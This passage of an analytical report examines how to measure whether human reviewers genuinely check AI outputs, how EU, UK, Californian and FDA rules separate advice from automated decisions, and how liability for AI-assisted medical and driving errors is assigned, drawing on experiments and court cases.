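| | Careful reviewer, accurate AI | Nominal reviewer, poor AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs from the AI | 10 | 200 |
| Wrong outputs the reviewer corrects | 9 | 9 |
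| Correct outputs the reviewer spoils | 1 | 1 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Share of wrong outputs corrected | 90% | 4.5% |
| Errors left after review | 2 | 192 |

Both reviewers override 1% of the outputs, and nine out of ten of their overrides are right. An auditor who examined only the overrides could not tell the reviewers apart, but one who also examined 100 accepted outputs from each would probably find no errors in the first reviewer's set and about 19 in the second's.

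A high override rate is not good evidence of real review either. In a study by Angelova and colleagues, most of the bail judges overrode the algorithm no more accurately than chance. It can still be informative to track whether the rate changes. If an update makes the AI less accurate and reviewers still override it just as often, they have probably not noticed.

The time spent on each case can show that a review was nominal. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so an average that short means the doctor relied on the software's match. But reviewers can make some sound decisions very quickly, such as when a radiologist sees that a marked area has not changed since an earlier scan. A long time does not prove that the review was real, because the reviewer may have left the file open while answering the phone. An organisation should therefore work out how long it takes just to open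 and read the necessary evidence, and treat anything shorter as a warning sign.

The most direct measure is the correction rate, the share of known errors that reviewers correct. An organisation can calculate it from planted test cases or from errors that come to light later. The Claude Code experiment shows what it adds to the other two measures. A careful user might also approve 97% of commands if nearly all were harmless, so the approval rate alone could not reveal a problem. The correction rate did, because testers blocked only 13.6% of obviously dangerous commands. Their performance fell during a session, so an organisation should also measure the correction rate late in a shift, when reviewers have already approved many cases.

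An evaluation of human review also has to count the correct outputs that reviewers change to wrong ones, and to measure wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately. If staff at a benefits office catch most undeserved payments but almost no wrongful refusals, their review protects public money but is little more than a formality for claimants.

Reviewers may correct few errors because they lack time, information or authority, so a poor correction rate does not show that they are to blame. The Allegheny County hotline staff, who were less likely to follow faulty scores, could consult other information and had the authority to disagree. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute adds in its summary of that study that such oversight is more feasible where people have experience of making the decisions without an automated system. By contrast, Polish counsellors had four minutes and a warning on the screen,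 and Dutch officials had a score with no explanation. Before replacing or retraining its reviewers, an organisation could give some of them more time and the evidence behind each output, and see whether they correct more errors.

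## Where the law draws the line between advice and decision

An organisation whose reviewers correct few errors may also have a legal problem, because several laws treat a decision differently if a person took part only formally. These laws define real involvement differently. We can compare them using a hypothetical office where software scores every application for a loan or a benefit and an official decides each case. Two officials there each make decisions that match the score in 99 cases out of 100. The careful one reads every file and agrees so often because the score is usually right. The hurried one accepts the score within seconds unless something looks odd.

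### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

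Because of the word "solely", it seemed easy to avoid the rule by having an official sign each decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made this harder in December 2023 with its ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

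The court applied three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay, which SCHUFA's software did automatically. On the third condition, the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges concluded that when a score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, calculating it is itself the decision.

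The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have nobody to ask for an explanation of the score. SCHUFA would not have to give one under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The SCHUFA judgment is hard to apply to a careful official. If a lender buys scores from an agency and refuses nearly everyone with a low one, the score seems to play a determining role no matter who makes the decision. But a careful official could reply that they agreed with the score without drawing on it, and would have refused the same people anyway. The rate of agreement cannot settle this, because a court would need to know what the official would have done with a different score. The result in SCHUFA depended on a factual finding about how lenders used the scores (Verfassungsblog,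 2023), so a lender with different habits might get a different answer.

It is also unclear how far the judgment covers an office that calculates its own scores. The court's argument about a gap in protection involved an agency, a bank and an applicant. A benefits office that owns the software can explain both the score and the decision. The court's broad reading of "decision" could still apply, but the practical reason for it would be weaker.

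For scores calculated in-house, a Dutch ruling from April 2023 may be a better guide. Uber had blocked several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic, and treated the decisions as automated. Under that approach, the careful official's review would count as human involvement if the office had records to distinguish it from the hurried official's, which would not count.

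The Court of Justice has since strengthened the right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs that claim against the customer's right to an explanation. SCHUFA's refusal to discuss its factors and weights would be much harder to defend today.

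### A proposed amendment

Article 22 may soon change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it in the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. AK Europa, which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, warned in *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban on solely automated decisions. National governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, appear to have resisted. The digital rights network EDRi found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the Council's text had dropped the changes to the article's structure.

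The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, still includes a change that would help lenders. Under it, an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A bank could then more easily use a score to decide loan applications. The change would not help a benefits office, which does not normally have a contract with its claimants and would still need a law or explicit consent to automate its decisions.

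None of this is in force. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the governments agreed on their position in October 2026, but negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has its own. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that this should happen in February.

### The AI Act's duties for overseers

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their use, which avoids much of the argument about who decided. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and their eligibility for public benefits. Software for a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does only minor or preparatory work, but not if it profiles people by automatically evaluating things such as their finances, health or behaviour. The imagined office's score would therefore almost certainly be high-risk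 whichever official was at the desk.

Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
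- interrupt the system, for example with a stop button.

The organisation that uses the system has a separate duty to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It would have trouble meeting that duty if it gave an official seven minutes per file and a target for how often to agree with the system's score.

Article 14 is unusual in mentioning automation bias by name, but awareness of the bias is a weak protection against it. The physicians in Pakistan were still susceptible to a chatbot's errors after training. In the heart-sound experiment, few participants noticed that the AI was malfunctioning, although noticing malfunctions is part of the first ability on the list. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so an office could supply the training, the screen and the stop button without ever finding out whether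 its officials correct any errors.

The Act is stricter about software that identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two people must normally verify it separately. Because each of them must confirm the match, the rule protects people from false matches, but it does nothing about matches the software misses.

None of these duties applies to the imagined office yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and that the postponement for stand-alone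 systems covers credit assessment.

### What oversight requires in practice

In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published a more practical account, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. It offers no legal interpretation but sets a higher standard than the legislation does. It defines oversight as meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions. The reviewer in the earlier worked example improved the results of an AI that was right 90% of the time but worsened those of an AI that was right 95% of the time. By the EDPS's definition, the same work would count as meaningful oversight of only the first system.

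The EDPS also warns that formal authority to override a system may not be enough, because officials can fear the consequences if the system later proves right. In 2017 police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final say on each suspect but frequently followed the rating. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

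Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the process is automated and apply effective oversight accordingly. The imagined office would have to start from that presumption because its officials follow the score 99% of the time. This seems sensible, since that figure could reflect either careful review or hurried approval. The presumption does little harm to a careful official, and it requires the office to check whether a hurried one is contributing anything. The practical methods the EDPS lists include auditing, checking samples of decisions, and collecting feedback from the people affected.

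### Human involvement in the UK and California

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This definition took effect in February 2026. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but do not have to follow it.

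The line between advice and decision matters less in the UK than in the EU, because the UK now generally allows automated decisions. An organisation that makes a significant automated decision must tell the person about it, let them respond, provide human intervention if they ask, and let them contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive information such as health data, so an office that scores disability claims would have less freedom than one that scores loan applications.

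California's privacy regulator has gone further in defining what the human must do. Its rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. The definition of human involvement, as quoted by Faegre Drinker (2025), requires the reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, to review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis. The rules apply to significant decisions about lending, housing, education, work or health care, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*.

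An earlier draft would also have covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, which would have come close to the position in SCHUFA. The regulator removed that provision in May 2025 after widespread criticism, and a business can now avoid the rules by having a qualified person genuinely review each case. Businesses already using technology that the rules cover must comply by January 2027. The rules do not bind government offices. California's privacy law also exempts much of the customer data that banks hold under federal law, so the rules are more likely to apply to an employer's hiring score than to a bank's credit score.

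The two officials would probably fare as follows, taking a private lender as the example for California and assuming that no exemption applies:

| | Careful official | Hurried official | If the decision counts as automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Unclear since SCHUFA | Automated | Prohibited unless an exception applies |
| UK Act | Probably human | Probably automated | Usually allowed, with safeguards |
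| California rules | Human | Automated | Notice, access to information and, with exceptions, a right to opt out |

The UK and California tests depend on what happens inside the office. A rejected applicant cannot see how long the official spent on the file, and an office that wants to avoid the rules has little reason to measure it. The SCHUFA test is easier to check from outside, since a court can compare scores with outcomes across many applications, but it may penalise an office whose officials are careful and whose score is good.

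None of the three tests requires the review to improve the decision. In California, a reviewer who understands the score and studies the file for twenty minutes has provided human involvement even if they make the decision worse. The state laws that require a clinician's own judgement for insurance denials have the same limitation.

### Whether a clinician can check the reasons

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to draw a different line, between decision support that it regulates as a medical device and decision support that it does not. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with information about a patient or other medical information, such as clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The professional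 must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

Under the first condition, software that reads mammograms or chest X-rays is a device even when a radiologist makes every decision. For other software, the last condition is usually the hardest to meet. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, recommends that developers explain in plain language what information the software uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it performed in validation. Software for urgent decisions has trouble meeting this condition, because a clinician with seconds to act has no time to review how it reached its recommendation.

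The revision also relaxed the FDA's 2022 position that software offering a single recommendation, rather than a list of options, was a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A single answer may be easier to accept without thinking than a list, although lists misled radiologists more in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues.

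Suppose the two officials were doctors using software that recommends a drug and shows the guideline behind it, and only the careful one read the guideline. The software would have the same legal status in both cases, because the FDA's test concerns what the developer intends and provides, not what a particular doctor does. This is almost the reverse of SCHUFA, where a score counted as a decision because of how customers habitually used it.

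The FDA's approach has a practical advantage because a regulator can inspect a product before release but cannot watch its future users. However, the earlier experiments on explanations and citations suggest that being able to review the reasons often does not protect people from wrong advice. The test would be more informative if developers had to show that clinicians who saw the basis for a wrong recommendation usually rejected it.

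### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, has argued that this approach rests on a mistake. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that called for human oversight. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some insisted that officials keep their discretion, and some required human input to be meaningful. Green's first objection is that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which people mostly cannot do. The research suggests that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, that their overrides often make decisions worse, and that explanations and training do not reliably help.

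The second objection is that the rules can do harm even when everyone obeys them. Instead of defending a faulty or controversial algorithm, a government can answer that an official makes the final decision. The official's presence makes the algorithm look safe, so nobody asks whether the government should be using it at all. In Poland, the state could describe the system as advice because counsellors had the power to change a profile, though they rarely used it. The objection would also apply to a broad promise of human control, such as the international agreement that the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for in November 2026, unless it came with evidence that people could exercise that control.

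Much of the evidence published since 2022 supports Green's first objection, including the results for the testers of Claude Code and for most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study. But the objection is too strong if it means that people can never oversee an algorithm well, because the hotline staff in Allegheny County and the judges in Dane County improved on the software's advice in some respects. Both groups had information that the software lacked. Whether oversight works seems to depend on the setting, but a rule that simply requires a human applies equally to settings where oversight works and settings where it doesn't.

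Before a public agency uses an algorithm for a decision, Green would require it to justify that use and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification before the agency went ahead. For the imagined office, the evidence could come from planting cases, some with wrong scores, and checking whether the careful official corrects more errors than the hurried one.

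Such proof soon goes out of date, because a software update changes which errors reach the officials, and their attention can decline after months of correct scores. The office would therefore have to repeat the test. A small council might find the testing too expensive and give up useful software, although Green would probably accept that if the alternative were untested oversight.

The law could instead regulate the outcome and let the organisation decide how to use its staff. It might, for example, allow no more than 2% of an office's refusals to be wrong and have an independent auditor re-examine a random sample. If 5% of refusals were wrong, a sample of 200 would contain about ten wrong ones, compared with the four expected at the limit, which would be enough to raise serious concern. A sample of 50 would be much less useful, because more than a quarter of such samples would contain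 at most one wrong refusal and so appear to meet the limit. The office could comply by using better software, better officials or fewer automated refusals, but an official who did not reduce errors would no longer help it comply.

This works only where an auditor can establish the right answer. An auditor can often do so for a benefit with clear income rules, but not for a refused loan or a Polish job-centre profile. An office could also stay within an overall error limit while making most of its errors about one group, such as people with irregular work, so the law would need separate limits for the groups most at risk.

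An outcome rule also leaves out a person's chance to give their side and contest a decision, which Article 22 and the UK Act protect. A claimant may care about this even if the office is right 98% of the time, and their account may contain facts that were never in the data. Intervention on request also directs the official to cases where someone has a specific complaint, which is easier than watching for rare errors in a long queue. But it depends on people coming forward. If as few people complained as reportedly appealed against UnitedHealth's denials, an office that relied on complaints alone might never learn of most of its errors.

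## Who is blamed when an expert follows or overrules the AI

Someone who does find out that an error harmed them may sue, and a court must then decide who pays. In a medical negligence case, a patient normally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, that the doctor breached it by acting as no reasonably careful doctor would have, and that the breach caused the harm. Suppose a radiologist dismisses an AI's alert on a brain scan and the patient did have a bleed. Nobody will dispute that the radiologist owed the patient a duty of care, so the lawyers will argue about whether a careful radiologist could have dismissed the alert and whether earlier treatment would have prevented the harm.

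AI affects the argument about breach most, because it records a second opinion that a lawyer can compare with the doctor's. It can also make causation harder to prove. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* argues that if nobody can reconstruct how the software reached its output, it is unclear whether to blame the physician who relied on it or the developers who tested it badly.

### The few rulings so far

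No well-known judgment has yet decided whether a doctor was negligent for following or overruling a modern diagnostic AI. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha's review of the case law, *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), had to rely largely on disputes about ordinary software.

Two American cases, neither involving an AI that offered a diagnosis, illustrate what a patient can face when suing a supplier. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, a patient sued the maker of a surgical robot that had malfunctioned during his operation. He lost because he had no expert evidence that a defect had caused his injuries, and an appeals court upheld the result in 2010. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), another appeals court let a claim proceed against the supplier of hospital ordering software that had allegedly changed a doctor's request for continuous oxygen monitoring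 into occasional checks.

Most malpractice claims settle in private, and those that reach court take years, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* explains. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to imagine they are jurors. Their answers are evidence of how people assign blame, which is only one factor in a verdict.

### Accepting or rejecting a recommended dose

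Legal scholars warned in 2019 that doctors might be afraid to follow an AI that recommended unusual treatment, because the law tends to protect those who keep to standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with a fictional ovarian cancer patient. Her hospital's AI recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large. The doctor either follows the advice or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms the patient in every version. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

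Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults in 2023 and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. German courts rely heavily on independent, court-appointed medical experts, so physicians' opinions matter more there than the public's.

| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
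|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted nonstandard advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected nonstandard advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The journal prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale. The confidence intervals for the comparisons imply a value close to 6.07.

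In every sample, the doctor who rejected standard advice got the lowest average rating. That rating was always significantly lower than the one for accepting standard advice, but not always significantly lower than the other two. This doctor had gone against both standard practice and the AI, so it is unclear from the low rating alone how much the AI mattered.

Comparing ratings of the same dose is more informative. US adults in 2023 rated the large dose 5.16 if the AI had recommended it and 4.74 if the AI had recommended the standard one. They rated the standard dose 5.45 with the AI's support and 5.03 without it. The AI's support therefore raised the rating of either dose by about 0.42 points, while keeping to standard practice raised it by 0.29. In 2020 the AI's support had raised ratings by 1.22 points, so the penalty for overruling an AI may have shrunk, although the two studies recruited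 people through different companies.

When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, participants in the newer study judged accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable. This finding is well supported for US adults, whose 90% confidence interval ran from 0.10 points in favour of rejecting to 0.36 in favour of accepting. It is less certain for German physicians, whose interval reached 0.67 in favour of accepting, almost as large as the gap they showed for standard advice. Both results contradict the warning that doctors would be blamed more for following unusual advice from an AI.

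Hindsight may explain part of the penalty for overruling the AI. When the doctor rejected its advice and the patient came to harm, participants could infer that the AI had been right. The experiment had no version in which a doctor rejected bad advice and the patient did well, because such a patient would have no reason to sue.

For the same reason, a doctor cannot use the ratings to work out which choice carries less legal risk overall. Suppose following the AI harms 10% of patients and the doctor is held liable in 40% of those cases, while overruling it harms 5% and the doctor is held liable in 60% of those. After an injury, a doctor who overruled the AI is more likely to be liable, but overruling it carries a lower total risk of liability, at 3% rather than 4%.

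### When the AI finds what the radiologist missed

*The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article on the UK and Ireland, cites a review in which most claims against radiologists alleged a missed or delayed diagnosis of a tumour. In an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues told 1,334 mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

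Jurors in four of the five conditions also learned what an AI had found. Two of those groups were told its error rate as well. The false omission rate is the share of all-clears that are wrong, and the false discovery rate is the share of alarms that are false. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of jurors who sided with the patient:

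| What jurors learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It found it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors were significantly harsher on the radiologist when the AI had found the missed abnormality, but not significantly more lenient when the AI had missed it too. Telling jurors the AI's error rates clearly helped the radiologist in the brain bleed case. In the cancer case, both changes were in the same direction, but with only about 136 jurors in each group, they could be due to chance.

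In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic, and sympathise more with the radiologist once they learn that it makes mistakes. That is plausible, but the error rates may also have misled them. If half of an AI's alarms are real, a flagged scan is as likely as not to show a bleed before the radiologist looks at it, so the radiologist has reason to look very carefully. The 1% false omission rate is less impressive than it sounds. An AI that misses one bleed in ten and wrongly flags one healthy scan in ten would have roughly that rate if 10% of scans showed a bleed.

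### One reading or two

The same team then tested whether a radiologist would be blamed less for reading the scan twice. In the 2026 experiment, published in *Nature Health*, 282 mock jurors read about the same brain bleed case. The AI had flagged the scan, and the radiologist had concluded that there was no bleed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result.

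*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, an early version of the paper, reports that 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) found a breach of duty when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist read it twice. The second figure is close to the 56.3% in the earlier experiment when no AI was involved, so reading twice may remove most of the added blame for overruling a correct alert. The experiment cannot show whether the difference came from looking twice or from forming an opinion before seeing the AI's.

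Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading every scan twice takes longer but should lower a practice's liability when the radiologist misses something. The radiologist was equally wrong and the patient equally harmed in both versions, so jurors were responding to the procedure. A hospital could therefore gain legal protection from a hasty first look that didn't help patients.

### The incentive to agree

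Radiologists who expect to be judged this way have a reason to follow an AI's alarms even when they think the alarms are false. Baird told Penn State that radiologists are under pressure because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high", and that patients go through needless scans and anxiety as a result.

Under the threshold rule for referring patients, a radiologist who fears being sued for overruling an alert will recall patients at a lower risk, because the fear makes a miss seem worse. If the threshold drops from 5% to 2%, patients with a risk between 2% and 5% have further tests, even though they would be better off without them by the radiologist's own estimate of the medical harms.

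Radiologists face no matching pressure to accept an AI's all-clear, because the mock jurors gave them little credit for agreeing with an AI that had also missed the abnormality. Fear of liability should therefore mainly lead to more false positives. Radiologists would also fear being blamed for disagreeing with the AI rather than for being inaccurate, whereas participants in the flight simulator showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for accuracy.

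In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey, 21 of 65 radiologists (32%) were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the AI.

The evidence that such worries change decisions is weaker. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read 90 chest X-rays with a simulated AI that raised eight false alarms. When the radiologists believed the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, they recommended follow-up on 86.0% of those false alarms, compared with 80.5% when they believed the results would be deleted. The difference was statistically significant, but it amounts to about two readings out of 40 because the analysis included only five radiologists, and they faced no risk of being sued.

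Deleting the AI's results might relieve some of the pressure, but hospitals need those records to detect malfunctions, and patients need them to prove claims.

### Mock juries and real ones

Real juries side with doctors much more often than these mock jurors did. In *Twenty Years of Evidence on the Outcomes of Malpractice Claims* (2009), the law professor Philip Peters found that US doctors won 80–90% of jury trials when the evidence of negligence was weak and about half when it was strong. In the NEJM AI experiment, more than half the jurors sided with the patient even when no AI was involved.

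The mock jurors decided alone after reading a short account, whereas a real jury hears experts from both sides, looks at the scan and argues for hours. Participants in the chemotherapy experiments had to assume that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, which a real patient might be unable to prove. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts of verdicts. The differences between versions are more useful because everyone faced the same artificial conditions, but a good expert witness might shrink or widen them.

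### The moral crumple zone

Doctors fear blame for errors that began in software they did not design. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human in an automated system can similarly protect the technology and its makers by absorbing the moral and legal blame, even if that person had little control over what happened.

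One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, and operators did not realise that the valve was stuck open. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Accounts of both accidents focused on human error, although the plant operators had misleading instruments and the pilots had little practice flying by hand at high altitude. People who received Robodebt claims were in a related position, because they bore the consequences of a calculation they could not inspect.

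The idea fits a case only if the person had little control and took most of the blame. Driving is a good test because courts have ruled on real crashes.

### The safety driver in Tempe

In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but had been looking down at a phone.

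The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because the designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and had reduced the crew from two people to one. The company could have checked recordings of its safety drivers but rarely did. The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

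Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company, which settled privately with Herzberg's family. Only its employee, Vasquez, was held criminally responsible, pleading guilty to endangerment in 2023 and receiving three years' probation.

The other half of Elish's idea fits less well. Vasquez had a brake and a steering wheel, and the investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But Uber had given one person the monitoring job that Bainbridge called impossible, on a car that rarely needed help. The company could have made it much less likely that any safety driver would fail in this way.

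### Tesla and the distracted driver

A Florida jury divided the blame in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. He dropped his phone and reached down for it with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

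In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla has appealed.

This verdict, from a real jury, only partly follows the crumple-zone pattern. The jury put two-thirds of the fault on the driver but still held Tesla liable, and because of punitive damages the company owes far more than its third of the compensation. One jury's decision is not enough to generalise from, however. Tesla won two earlier Autopilot trials in California in 2023, and the appeal could still change this result.

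### Moving responsibility when the car drives itself

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to settle who is to blame for a crash before it happens. The government can authorise a car to drive itself if it is at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. While an authorised system is driving, the person in the driver's seat (the "user-in-charge") cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives. A government-approved company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible instead. The user still has to insure the car and make sure passengers wear seatbelts.

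The car can prompt the user to take over, but it must allow time for this, and the immunity lasts until that time runs out. Under a 2018 law, injured people claim from the car's insurer, so they don't have to find out whether the software or the human made the mistake before being paid. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

None of this would have helped McGee, because Autopilot only assists a driver. The Act sharply distinguishes assisting from driving, and makes it an offence to market a car in a way that confuses the two. When a car falls just short of counting as self-driving, its driver remains fully responsible for monitoring the system, despite seldom having to intervene. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how courts will handle disputes about late or confusing requests to take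 over.

### Who should pay in medicine

In medicine, professional bodies disagree about how much of the blame should stay with the doctor. *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* (Payne, 2024) reports that the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license US doctors, holds that physicians remain responsible even if their hospital supplied the AI. In a survey of European radiologists by their professional society, 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, while another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer, according to *Radiologist burnout*.

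The AMA's liability framework of October 2026 favours sharing liability among physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI, with separate responsibilities for each, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The reasoning resembles Elish's, since the AMA objects to making physicians the last defence against problems in software that others built and installed.

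Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also targets indemnification clauses. Under such a clause, one party to a contract promises to cover the other's legal losses, so a standard contract can reverse the way the law divides responsibility. Suppose a court orders a developer to pay $600,000 and a hospital to pay $400,000. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer, it may end up paying the whole $1 million, and the developer has less reason to fix the fault.

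*Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November the AMA, which represents physicians and so has an interest in the outcome, called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products cause injuries. If lawmakers did this without making it easier to sue developers and hospitals, some patients would have nobody to recover money from.

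Shared liability can also make it harder for patients to prove their claims. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted by Medical Brief, expects the parties to blame one another, and patients to struggle to get information about how a product works or to show that a better design was possible. A surgical patient lost on similar grounds in the *Mracek* case.

The case for making developers liable is stronger for autonomous devices, because no doctor interprets the image before the result takes effect. The AMA argued in an older policy, described by MedTech Dive, that developers are best placed to manage liability for system failure and misdiagnosis. Developers choose the threshold and can correct a fault at every clinic with one update. The maker of IDx-DR has accepted this responsibility by contract, and Doctronic reportedly took out malpractice insurance for its software in Utah.

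Developer liability should still have limits. A clinic that uses eye-screening software on patients it was never tested for, or ignores the software's referrals, has made its own mistake. Liability could also distort the threshold for referral. A developer who pays damages for missed disease but not for needless referrals has a reason to make the software more sensitive, just as a radiologist who fears a lawsuit has a reason to recall more patients.

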